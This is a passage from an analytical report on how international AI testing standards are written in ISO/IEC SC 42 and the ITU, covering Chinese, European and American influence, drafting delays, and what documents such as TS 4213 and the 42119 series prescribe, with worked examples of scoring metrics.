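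According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the EU also has significant influence in ISO, while the United States is at a disadvantage there because its standards system is decentralised. The paper expects the EU to have less influence on AI than on other subjects, since Washington and Beijing both see AI standards as a matter of national security. Chinese officials follow European rules closely. CESI's slide deck *National AI Standardization Work Report* (July 2025) describes the EU's AI Act as already creating a "Brussels effect", meaning that EU rules spread to other markets because companies find it easier to follow them everywhere.

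China's rivals also disagree among themselves. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to avoid capture by "Beijing or Brussels", and count European regulation among the threats to American companies. EU countries vote separately in ISO, and Clingendael finds that they often vote differently. A testing standard that divided SC 42 might well set American companies that want few requirements against European regulators who want more, and China could side with either.

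### China's posts and projects in SC 42

Figures for SC 42 are a better test of these fears than totals for all of ISO. The following counts come from SESEC's report and from figures that China's market regulator gave at a press conference on 24 November 2026. The figures for experts in 2026 are from Wang and Cao (2026), *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a report by China's state broadcaster.

| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
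|---|---|---|
| Chinese experts in SC 42 | December 2025 | Over 100 |
| Chinese registrations in SC 42 | November 2026 | 155 |
| Chinese experts in all ISO and IEC work on AI | November 2026 | Nearly 400 |
| Published SC 42 documents that Chinese experts led | December 2025 | 6 |
| SC 42 documents under way that Chinese experts lead | December 2025 | 5 |
| General AI standards in ISO and IEC that China says it leads | November 2026 | 29 |
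| AI standards for particular industries that China says it leads | November 2026 | 49 |

At the end of 2025, China had over 100 of the more than 800 experts on SC 42, or roughly one in eight. The later figure of 155 may not mean that the delegation has grown by half, because the Chinese term refers to registrations, and an engineer who belongs to two working groups could be counted twice. The regulator also says that China has experts in every SC 42 working group, so they can comment on any draft from the beginning.

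SESEC reports that Chinese experts convene WG 2, on data, and WG 5, on computational approaches, and that WG 5 also has a Chinese secretary. The 2024 officer list assigned WG 2 to the United States, so China seems to have gained that post since. China would then convene two of the five standing groups, but not the joint group on testing AI systems, for which the same list names a British convenor.

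The six published documents are two International Standards, two Technical Specifications and two Technical Reports, and only the International Standards required the committee's highest level of agreement. One of the six, a 2022 Technical Specification on measuring how well machine learning systems classify things, deals directly with evaluation. China led work on that document, and Chinese experts are now leading work on its successor, which covers more kinds of task. SESEC's report contains no sign that other members resisted China taking the lead again.

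### What the figure of 78 includes

The regulator's total of 78 international AI standards is much larger than the 11 documents in SC 42. The English report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, says that China "has spearheaded the development" of the 78, which a reader could easily take to mean that all of them are finished.

The Chinese reports show that the total mixes work at different stages. Fu's examples include a standard on using AI in smart city operations, a project that ISO or IEC members had only just approved and that involves experts from 16 countries. Another example is a published standard on predictive maintenance, the use of data to predict when a machine will need repair. Fu describes it as the first international standard on using AI to maintain industrial equipment. The same list of achievements includes two published standards on smart water management.

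The total also covers many committees. Fifteen Chinese technical bodies share the 49 industry standards, on subjects such as smart cities and manufacturing that would normally belong to committees other than SC 42. The other 29 are closer to SC 42's subjects, including data governance and trustworthiness, but they still outnumber the 11 SC 42 documents. New projects in the intervening 11 months may explain some of the difference, and work in other ISO and IEC committees may explain more. The regulator gave no breakdown by committee or stage, so its figures don't show how many of the 78 are published SC 42 standards or how many concern testing.

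Officials have reasons to count generously. In 2024, the industry ministry set a target for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, and a count of 78 China-led standards makes that target look easy to meet. Local governments keep their own counts. According to the Hongqiao International Economic Forum's *人工智能国际标准赋能产业升级* (2025), a Shanghai official said the city had led or taken part in 53 international AI standards, a figure that does not separate the two roles. These counts help track Chinese effort but are a poor measure of what Chinese experts have persuaded others to accept.

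Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, offered better evidence at the same press conference. According to Fu, he said that EU bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality, as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. If European assessors do use it, a text with a Chinese project leader has entered a rival's regulatory system, which a count of projects could not show. In Fu's account, Fan did not name the bodies. It would also be hard to call this a Chinese victory over Europe, since European national bodies could comment and vote on the standard before ISO and IEC published it.

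### Leading a project and controlling its text

Sheehan and Feldgoise give the main reply to the contest view. They wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in 2023, when members of Congress and much of the Washington press had begun to describe standards bodies as under Chinese attack. They accept that the Chinese government has tried to manipulate international organisations, but argue that its critics misunderstand how standards bodies work.

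To find out how common manipulation was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to NIST in 2021. NIST had asked specifically about Chinese influence. Only one submission described a case of undue influence, and two others mentioned the concern without giving an example. American standards professionals told Sheehan and Feldgoise in private that Chinese participants usually follow the rules, that some of their proposals are good, and that groups quickly dismiss the weak ones.

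The sample is small, and Sheehan and Feldgoise point out that respondents may have been cautious because they feared retaliation in China or an excessive reaction in Washington. The submissions also covered standards in general, at a time when SC 42 had published little. They are reasonable evidence against a general Chinese takeover, but weak evidence about AI testing in 2026.

A stronger argument is that anyone who wants to impose a bad standard has to get it through the committee and then persuade companies to use it. In ISO, the project leader must answer other experts' comments, and China has one vote among SC 42's 49 participating members. If a poor text passed anyway, companies could ignore it. ISO's committee on shipping containers once published several options when members could not agree, and left the choice to the market.

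Yet Sheehan and Feldgoise also note that whoever writes an early draft often has an outsized influence on the final standard. Later commenters tend to argue about the existing text and may never ask whether the document should have had a different structure or measured something else. The Chinese government gives companies money and technical staff to prepare strong drafts. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite an estimate that one full-time standards engineer costs more than $300,000 a year, which keeps many universities, small firms and campaign groups away. A Chinese editor cannot dictate a test method, but on a specialised subject with five active countries, few people may be able to propose a different one.

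A recent project shows that China can lead work on a standard without controlling it. In SC 42, China leads work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, a Technical Specification on addressing risks in generative AI. China's market regulator presents it as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. In December 2025, the Chinese mirror committee discussed a national standard on the same subject, and SESEC's observer attended. The main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud. They had also contributed to the international text and based the national standard on its framework.

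Even so, an Alibaba Cloud expert said that the international document's technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The drafters of the national standard planned changes so large that it would not count as even a modified adoption of the international text. The scale of these changes suggests that China could not simply write its domestic rules into an ISO document. Many Chinese experts also wanted to publish the national standard first, partly to gain a first-mover advantage. The episode is less encouraging for those who hope for common practice, because China was preparing to depart from the international project while leading it.

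Sheehan and Feldgoise see a way for China to turn international standards against foreign companies. World Trade Organization rules push members to base domestic requirements on international standards. China can take one of its own standards to the ITU, where procedures are weaker, and then cite the standard's international status to require foreign firms in its market to follow it. They also say that Chinese subsidies paid to companies for each proposal have led to many weak submissions, which slow committees down. Clingendael reports the same complaint from people who work on standards.

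They advised Washington to keep China in the system, gather better data on manipulation, and help more Americans take part. They reported that American and European standards experts shared the view that excluding China would probably destroy the international system. Wong and Fedasiuk, who are much more worried about Chinese influence, also want the United States to do more in multilateral bodies and send more Americans to the meetings. The two pairs disagree mainly about how much influence China has already gained.

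### Voting blocs and the conditions for cooperation

Proof of manipulation would have to come from votes or from what happened to particular proposals. The best-known case is from telecommunications. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants at two meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. The same instruction would achieve nothing in an SC 42 ballot, because China has a single vote. It could matter more in a working group, where a convenor judges whether individual experts agree and a large delegation can make one opinion seem widespread.

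Any voting bloc in SC 42 would have to be made up of countries. Clingendael reports that China can sometimes persuade others to vote with it, and that European and other practitioners have seen members align their votes even though the rules forbid it, but it does not link this to AI. Neither Clingendael nor Sheehan and Feldgoise describe a bloc vote in an AI committee, or a case where either China or Western members blocked an AI proposal from the other side.

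The lack of public reports of conflict is only weak evidence that participants agree, because outsiders see little of what happens in working groups, and a proposal that its sponsor drops after a hostile discussion leaves hardly any public trace. Sheehan and Feldgoise recommended a survey of standards participants for this reason. So far, no documented case supports the claim that Chinese bloc voting shapes AI testing standards.

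Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, explains why rivalry might be sharper in some places than in others. She notes that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations.

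Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to three variables: who belongs to the organisation, which issues it works on, and what "game" its members are playing. In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Two companies that both gain from a common file format have a reason to settle on one even if each prefers its own, while two governments that want opposite rules on political speech have much less to gain from a common text. She found support for all three variables in what she calls a preliminary empirical analysis, so the pattern is better established than the weight of each cause.

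Her account fits evaluation well, and it also shows where a testing standard could cause conflict. Experts who discuss how many times to repeat a test are in the cooperative situation, since any sensible answer helps everyone compare results. If the standard has to define which answers about Taiwan count as safe, governments will care about the outcome and instruct their experts accordingly. A working group can avoid some of this conflict by specifying how to sample, score and report, while letting each country decide the content of sensitive categories. However, two laboratories could then follow the same standard and measure quite different things under the heading of safety.

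Attendance also fits her account, and shows that national bodies can keep working together while their governments compete over standards. American and British delegations went to the JTC 1 plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, four months after the US administration made countering Chinese influence an official aim.

### Beijing's turn towards norms and institutions

Some of the rivalry may now be moving outside standards bodies. Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues that Beijing used to spread its influence mainly by exporting infrastructure with technical standards built in, but now puts more effort into the norms and institutions of AI governance. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that connected AI with development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia lead a group of 80 countries and UN entities on building AI capacity in poorer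 countries. Basu expects the world AI cooperation organisation that Li Qiang proposed in 2025 to help China build agreement among its partners before it takes positions to the UN.

Zhu had already argued that older multilateral frameworks for standards were losing importance, and that the United States and China were discussing new bilateral ones. But SC 42 has kept gaining participating members, and the Chinese mirror committee planned to stay active there in 2026 and lead standards on generative AI risk and machine learning. Basu himself describes the diplomacy as complementing China's exports, so "pivot" may be too strong a word. China seems to be adding new channels while continuing to work in the committees.

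If Basu is right about the direction, the committees could become easier places to work, because China would have other venues for its political aims. The new diplomacy could also win China more committee votes, since many of SC 42's national bodies are from developing countries, the main audience for Beijing's message. Basu finds little sign so far that these countries are loyal to Beijing. They use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese training seminars, but they have not explicitly endorsed Beijing's diplomatic programme or the new institutions it proposes. Many also see value in human rights safeguards, and they deal with China, the EU and the United States according to their own development goals.

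## The view that committee standards are too slow and too general

The third view holds that committee standards for testing the most capable models will probably be too late or too general to be useful, which would give delegations little reason to cooperate on them or compete over them. On this view, a smaller and more expert group should write these standards instead. Fort gives the fullest version of the argument about who should write which standards.

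### Fort's three forums

Fort starts with the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. She thinks they suit standards work because they employ technical experts, already cooperate internationally, and can bring companies and researchers together at home. She compares three groups of countries through which the institutes could work, rating each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is how quickly the group can write and revise standards as AI changes. Legitimacy depends on whether the relevant countries and interests are involved and trust the result. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write requirements that someone can check objectively.

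| Forum | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that Fort thinks suit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement, product testing and performance |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management |
| All of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interface and networking |

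The first forum would have eleven members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fort expects such a group to write standards quickly and revise them regularly, using the institutes' own research. She rates its legitimacy low because most members are rich countries and others, above all China, might reject its standards. The established standards bodies might also resent losing their leading position. But she thinks other countries might copy the standards because of the institutes' reputation. In 2024 most institutes had no mandate to write standards, and some signatories had no institute.

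The forum with China could be as small as the American institute and one Chinese counterpart. Fort named CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as the closest candidates. She considered a two-party version because China might not want to join a group made up mostly of American allies. Both countries have the technical knowledge and plenty of people who know how standards bodies work, but they would probably negotiate in private, without companies, civil society or most other countries. Fort saw American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies as the main obstacle. The forum would also need strong political backing, which she thought might come during preparations for the AI summit in France. The summit took place in February 2025, and China is still outside the government testing network.

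SC 42 would be the easiest forum to use because it already exists. By August 2024, it had published 31 standards and had 35 more under way. Fort rates its expertise low because its members are general standards organisations that collect the views of interested parties at home, which gives industry a chance to dominate. She proposes that the safety institutes advise their national bodies and supply experts to the working groups. Responsiveness is harder to fix, because the process is slow and SC 42 works only on what its members propose and approve, even when a safety problem is urgent.

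These ratings are Fort's own judgements, and her matching of forums to standards is open to question. Her example of a suitable project for SC 42 is shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Yet she also cites a 2024 NIST plan that lists interpretability among the subjects needing more basic research before they are ready for standards, and shared testing practices among those that are ready and urgent. On that evidence, SC 42 has a better chance of success with testing than with interpretability.

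Fort rates the expertise of the forum that includes China as high, so a lack of expertise can't explain why she keeps testing standards out of it. Her remaining reason is shared values, which applies better to safety thresholds than to rules for recording a test. She also treats the three forums as complementary. The allied group could write a testing standard first and submit it to SC 42 later.

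### How long the documents take

Fort gives no dates for individual projects, but public records of the testing documents allow a rough check of her low rating for responsiveness. SC 42 and the committee for software engineering are writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is an overview that applies existing software testing standards to AI. ISO/IEC started the project on 21 February 2022 and published the document on 3 November 2025, more than 44 months later.

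ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), Recommendation F.748.77, took less time, almost 28 months. The ITU registered it on 22 August 2023. According to ITU records, the study group consented to the text on 17 October 2025, and approval followed on 14 December.

The table sets these two finished documents beside three projects that were still under way when last recorded.

| Document | Start | Latest recorded stage | Time between |
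|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T F.748.77, foundation models | August 2023 | Approved, December 2025 | Almost 28 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of AI testing | February 2022 | Published, November 2025 | 44 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | November 2022 | Draft, August 2026 | 45 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, generative text systems | September 2025 | Early draft, July 2026 | 10 months |
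| Revision of ISO/IEC TS 4213, classification performance | May 2024 | Draft for enquiry, July 2026 | 26 months |

ISO/IEC counts a new project's development time from registration, which excludes the earlier vote by members to begin the project. For ISO/IEC TS 25568, the Chinese-led project on generative AI risks, members voted on ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, which added 12 weeks.

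In 2026, the leading developers have been releasing new flagship models several times a year. A company that released one every four months would release eleven in the time SC 42 spent on Part 2, and seven in the time the ITU spent on F.748.77. A standard for testing a particular model would therefore be several generations out of date when it was published.

A long project can also miss a change in the kind of system that people need to test. SC 42 began Part 2 nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and published it almost three years after that release. By then Singapore had proposed a separate document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, for systems that answer written prompts with text. In its proposal to the committee, Singapore argued that the general testing documents gave only high-level guidance and did not explain how to assess generative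 systems.

SC 42 was also slow to start. ISO/IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming (trying to make a system fail or misbehave), as a project in April 2025. It registered Part 8 that September, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. By the summer of 2026, a working group had prepared a draft of Part 8, but ISO/IEC still listed it at the first stage after registration. If Part 8 takes as long as Part 2 did, it will be published in May 2029.

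Most of this time went into writing the text and getting experts to agree on it, and little went into formal voting. The eight-week ballot on a Technical Specification is about 4 percent of the time that Part 2 took. At the ITU, 787 of the 845 days passed before the study group consented to the text, and the fast approval route took the other 58. SC 42 has held plenaries about twice a year since 2018, and many of its experts have other jobs, so a disagreement unresolved at one meeting can easily last until the next.

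A smaller group might draft faster, as Fort expects, but there is little evidence of how much faster. The allied testing network, founded in 2024, did not need approval from dozens of national bodies, yet it did not complete its first best-practice document until 2026. It was running joint tests in the meantime.

### What a published standard cannot contain

Anyone can buy an ISO/IEC standard, which also limits committee work, and working faster would not change that. ISO/IEC sells the 34-page Part 2 for 159 Swiss francs, a price that will not stop a model developer or a government. The ITU's text is meant for general use.

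Many tests work only if the developer has not seen the questions. If a standard printed its test questions, they would soon leak into training data. Testers with spare questions can replace exposed ones in a few days, but a committee would have to revise the standard.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are also risky to publish. To find out whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, testers need detailed tasks and a guide to what counts as a correct answer. Those materials could help an attacker directly, or show which steps are the hardest and most worth working on. SC 42 could not keep them secret even before publication, because its drafts go to dozens of national bodies, which consult companies and researchers at home. A confidential annex on such tests would also fall outside the American export exemption for standards work, which covers only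 texts that are published or meant for publication.

A standard can still govern how testers handle questions that it does not contain. It could require them to keep some questions unpublished, record who has seen them, check whether they have leaked into training data, and replace them after a set number of uses. It could also specify what to disclose about a secret test, such as the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and the scorers' qualifications. A Chinese and a British institute could follow the same rules with entirely different questions. Readers would know how each had reached its result, though they could not compare the scores directly.

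Committees also leave out details that they have no need to keep secret. The Part 8 proposal excludes quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts, which would not help an attacker. There may be good reasons to leave this number open, since a shopping assistant needs less testing than a medical one. But the omission allows tests of very different thoroughness. SC 42 could reduce this problem by setting minimum numbers for different levels of risk, if its members could agree on them.

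A smaller forum with China probably could not share the most sensitive tests either. Allied governments can exchange secret material under existing security agreements. American and Chinese officials would have no such protection, and would worry about revealing their own weaknesses even in private. Fort's choice of incident plans as the example for the two countries partly reflects this difficulty. The limit on published content is therefore a good argument for testing dangerous capabilities among allies, but a weaker one for preferring a US–China forum to SC 42.

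### Whether the committees can work around the delay

Defenders of the committees can point out that timeliness is a stated aim of the ISO/IEC procedures, which give committees several ways to work faster. The most obvious is the Technical Specification, a format that shortens the voting, which was never the slow part, and may also help experts settle for a less complete text. But Part 2 was a Technical Specification and still took 44 months, and Part 3, which is meant to be one too, was still in draft after 45 months.

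Another possible answer is that committees can revise standards quickly. They usually do so every five years, but Fort notes that they can start at any time. SC 42 started early on the Chinese-led specification TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022). It came out on 13 October 2022, and the committee had marked it for revision by 1 May 2024, less than 19 months later.

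The revision itself has been slow. ISO/IEC reached the enquiry draft in July 2026, 26 months after it marked the 2022 text for revision. A later ISO/IEC record dates the same decision to 23 October 2025, only nine months before the draft, perhaps because the committee had restarted the project or changed its type. The revision also goes beyond an update, since it adds three other kinds of task, such as recommendation, and would turn the Technical Specification into an International Standard. A narrow correction might go faster, but the 2022 text had been the current edition for well over three years when the enquiry draft appeared.

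ITU focus groups can start work before a formal project exists. They can include AI researchers who would never pay to join a study group, and their reports can give testers something to try, but the parent study group still has to write and agree on the Recommendation. The dates for F.748.77 show that the ITU could save the most time in the study group's drafting stage. Because the dates cover only the formal project, they don't show whether earlier work in a focus group would have shortened that project.

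The best reply is that standards can set rules for reporting tests instead of prescribing the questions. Test questions may lose their value within months as models improve or the answers leak, but a rule that testers must report how many questions they used, how they chose them and how often they repeated each one should remain useful for years. TS 4213 gives some support for this. SC 42 published it seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, yet it covers ways to limit the leakage of information between training and testing, which remains a serious problem for evaluators of large language models.

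Procedural rules can also become outdated. TS 4213 also covers cross-validation, in which testers train a model several times on different parts of the data and compare the results. This is routine for a small classifier, but hardly anyone could afford to train a frontier model repeatedly just to test it. Rules that depend on how developers build a model will probably become outdated sooner than rules about what a tester must disclose. Long drafting times strengthen the case for disclosure rules, because a committee that needs three or four years to write a standard should include only what it expects to be true when it finishes.

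Fort's suggestion that allies write first and go to SC 42 later would let testers use a method while the committee was still working on it. Part 8, proposed by Singapore, a member of the allied testing network, already partly follows this path. The trade publication IDM, reporting the proposal in *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, noted that ISO standards typically take several years of review and balloting. The proposal cites the network's joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and a red-teaming guide from Japan's safety institute. SC 42 registered the project seven months after the February tests, so practice among allies can enter the committee fairly quickly even if publication takes much longer. China took no part in the joint tests, but its experts can comment on the draft of Part 8 and its national body can vote on it.

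## What the ISO/IEC testing standards prescribe and who writes them

SC 42 covers AI evaluation in several documents rather than a single standard. One describes how to score a classifier, and another how to plan the tests of a whole system. Others, still in draft, cover red teaming and the assessment of chatbots. Most of these documents began as a proposal from one country.

| Document | What it offers a tester | Country that led or proposed it | Editors on public record | State |
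|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213:2022 | Rules for scoring classifiers | China | None found | Published |
| Revision of 4213 | Rules for scoring four kinds of task | China | Lingzhong Meng (China), Michael Thieme (United States) | Enquiry |
| TS 42119-2 | How to apply software testing standards to AI | South Korea | Jeon Jonghong, Stuart Reid | Published |
| TS 42119-3 | Approaches to verification and validation | India | Raghavendra Bhat | Draft |
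| TS 42119-7 | Guidance on red teaming | South Korea | A Korean institute, ETRI | Early draft |
| TS 42119-8 | Benchmarking and red teaming of text generators | Singapore | None found | Early draft |
| TS 25568 | Guidance on generative AI risks | China | None found | In development |

### Rules for scoring a classifier

TS 4213 goes into the most detail about how to calculate test results. It covers classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, such as spam and ordinary email. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TS 4213 : 2022* (2023), which adopts the text unchanged, sets out five steps: choose the task, specify the metrics, run the evaluation, collect the model's outputs and calculate the results.

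ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a tester who ignores a recommendation can still claim to follow the standard. TS 4213 has few requirements, but they are strict. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare, and that data must not overlap with the training data. They must not use information from the test set to tune a model. They must keep the hardware and system software unchanged during the assessment and report any acceleration, such as specialised chips.

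Some of this is hard to apply to the largest models. An outside tester who cannot see the training data cannot confirm that it excludes the test items. Because TS 4213 requires identical test data, institutes with different secret test sets also cannot use it to compare their countries' models.

Much of the practical advice in TS 4213 consists of recommendations. In one example, a classifier is meant to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the classifier may score well by recognising the person, without having learned anything useful about accents. In another, all the cat pictures are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, so the classifier may learn to sort by resolution. TS 4213 also describes statistical tests for deciding whether two models really differ, and corrections for making many comparisons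 at once.

### How one classifier gets several scores

A constructed example shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose a laboratory uses a classifier to find harmful answers among 1,000 chatbot replies, and human reviewers have already established that 50 are harmful. The classifier catches 30 harmful replies (true positives) and misses 20 (false negatives). It also flags 40 harmless replies (false positives) and passes the other 910 (true negatives).

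Accuracy is the share of all replies that the classifier labels correctly. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A tester can calculate F1 for either class and average the two results. A macro average gives both classes equal weight, and a weighted average counts each in proportion to its size.

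| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (30 + 910) / 1,000 | 94.0% |
| F1 with harmful replies as the positive class | 60 / (60 + 40 + 20) | 50.0% |
| F1 with harmless replies as the positive class | 1,820 / (1,820 + 20 + 40) | 96.8% |
| Macro F1 | Mean of 50.0% and 96.8% | 73.4% |
| Weighted F1 | (50 × 50.0% + 950 × 96.8%) / 1,000 | 94.5% |

All five figures are correct, but accuracy is the most misleading. A program that labelled every reply harmless would be right 950 times out of 1,000, giving it an accuracy of 95.0%, higher than the real classifier's 94.0%. TS 4213 advises testers to consider trivial baselines like this one, and not to compare models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced. Both points are recommendations, so a laboratory could report the 94.0% and still meet the requirements on scoring.

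The text defines F1 more strictly. With only two classes, F1 is the score for the positive class, so a laboratory that followed the definition could not present 73.4% simply as "F1". For tasks with three or more classes, TS 4213 defines macro and weighted averages and requires testers to report why they chose one over another. However, its two-class definition does not specify which class is positive. If a Chinese laboratory treated harmful replies as positive and a British one treated harmless replies as positive, they would report 50.0% and 96.8% respectively for the same classifier on the same data.

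Two laboratories could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance which class is positive. They could also publish the four counts, from which any reader can calculate every score in the table. If a standard required the counts, committee members would not have to agree on which metric is best.

### The Chinese and American editors of the revision

The revision of TS 4213 is the clearest case of Chinese and American experts sharing responsibility for a testing document. At its Seoul meeting in April 2024, the committee asked for a ballot on the new project and supported Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records no objection. The United States was willing to object to proposals, as it did at the same meeting to one on lightweight AI systems with a Korean editor.

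The new text, a project of the Chinese-convened WG 5, will cover regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping unlabelled items) and recommendation as well as classification. These are established tasks with well-known metrics, which probably made it easier to share the editing. None involves judging free text like a chatbot's answers. Still, many safety tests use a classifier to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so a rule for reporting that classifier's errors would help people who test large models.

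### Plans and procedures in the 42119 series

The 42119 series covers how to test a whole system, while TS 4213 starts from a task and a dataset. SC 42 set up the series at its meeting in Versailles in October 2024 by bringing together two existing projects, one led from South Korea and the other from India. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show only an abstention by Germany on that decision.

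Part 2, the Korean-led overview, builds on the 29119 series of software testing standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of LITD 30*, a guide for Indian experts, says that testers select test practices and techniques based on the risks of the particular system. Where the software standards already describe a technique, Part 2 explains how to use it on AI. The result is a reasoned test plan, and two laboratories that judged the risks differently could both follow Part 2 and run quite different tests.

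Jeon Jonghong of South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) first proposed the document. According to ETRI, he edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing specialist and technical director of STA Testing Consulting, an ETRI spin-off. A large international group approved the text, but its editors came from one institute and its spin-off. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* described it as the first core international standard on AI testing that Korea had initiated.

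Part 3 deals with verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need). It describes three approaches: formal methods (using mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property), simulation and evaluation. India proposed the project, and its editor, Raghavendra Bhat, works for Intel's Indian arm. The Indian bureau's list of contributors also includes people from Tata Consultancy Services, Samsung's Indian arm and the bureau itself. Large technology and outsourcing companies have an interest in such a document because their clients will ask them to show that an AI system works.

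Part 7, on red teaming, is another ETRI project. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* identifies the institute as both proposer and editor. The scope in ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* covers terms, the choice of objectives and routes of attack, and how to plan and carry out an exercise in line with the software testing standards. The guidance is meant to apply to any kind of AI technology. It should help organisations run orderly red-teaming exercises, but is less likely to show them how to calculate results that different laboratories could compare.

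Two committees disagreed over who should own this work, but the dispute was not between China and the West. In 2024 the software engineering committee, SC 7, proposed its own document on testing machine learning systems. SC 42 replied that the document overlapped heavily with what became Part 2 and that it would prefer the project not to go ahead. Otherwise, SC 42 wanted the project placed in JWG 2, the joint group the two committees already run.

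### What Singapore proposed in Part 8

Singapore's Part 8, which covers systems that answer written prompts with text, is the part closest to what the government testing bodies do, so it matters most for cooperation on evaluation. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the full proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*.

According to the proposal, methods for assessing these systems are fragmented, and industry, including model developers, increasingly wants standard ones. Part 8 would set requirements and give guidance for assessing the systems' safety as well as their general quality. It would also explain how to analyse and interpret results and how to document a test.

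Part 8 treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. Red teamers keep changing their prompts to find weaknesses, while a benchmark keeps the target fixed. Under the proposal, the standard would explain the strengths and limits of each, so that companies do not mistake a good benchmark score for evidence that nobody can break the system. The proposal also mentions open-source testing tools such as Moonshot and Inspect.

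Red teaming here means attacks through prompts. It excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs information from a model's outputs. The scope is also limited to text, which leaves out systems that produce images or sound. It covers AI agents only in part, because an agent can do damage through its actions even when its written answers look harmless. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies with outside testers, has already handled agentic applications, including one for hiring staff.

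The project's emphasis may have shifted from red teaming to benchmarking. The proposal gave most space to red teaming and would have relied on other SC 42 documents for benchmarking, but Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release with the country's media regulator, puts benchmarking first. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium that contributes to the draft, describes Part 8 as a document about what makes a benchmark useful. If the final text follows that description, it will help laboratories compare results more than the proposed version would have.

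Part 8 will also depend on documents that other countries lead. ISO/IEC 23282, which belongs to a joint group with a French convenor, covers the evaluation of systems that process language and includes requirements for implementing metrics. TR 42106, an Indian-led report, covers whether benchmarks can be graded by task difficulty and the setting in which people use the system. iTeh's *ISO/IEC TR 42106* lists it as under publication from February 2026, but as a Technical Report it can only inform testers.

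### Part 8 after the April 2026 meeting

Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, the opening day of the SC 42 plenary it was hosting. The press release listed Part 8 as a subject for discussion. More than 35 national bodies attended the plenary, including those of China and the United States, but their attendance does not show how many commented on Part 8 or what changes they wanted.

According to ISO's later entry, the meeting did not move the project beyond a working-group draft. The project is for a Technical Specification, although Singapore's press release calls it an international standard. The release also calls it the first of its kind for testing generative AI, but the ITU had approved assessment criteria for foundation models four months earlier.

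JWG 2 is drafting the document, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a record from the German standards body DIN. In Versailles, SC 42 approved Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom as the group's convenor until the end of 2027. The proposal, the press release and ISO's entry do not name an editor or attribute any of the draft to Chinese or American experts, though both countries may well have members in JWG 2.

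Singapore has commercial reasons for wanting the standard. On 18 May 2026, its government announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, and AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports early interest from PwC and several smaller testing firms. The foundation, which supports AI testing in Singapore, also says the sandbox has helped test 30 applications from 14 sectors, including a hospital chatbot for junior doctors and an internal assistant for a Thai banking group. An accredited tester in Singapore would find foreign customers more easily if its reports followed a method that those customers' national bodies had approved.

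Companies that buy or build chatbots in both China and the West need to know whether their product invents facts, leaks personal data or insults customers. Part 8 is therefore more likely to produce common practice for these everyday applications than for the most capable models.

### How one red-teaming exercise gets two success rates

The second constructed example shows what Part 8 would have to settle. Suppose a laboratory writes 200 prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. Because the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time, the laboratory tries each one 10 times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. Sixty attempts succeed, spread over 40 of the prompts.

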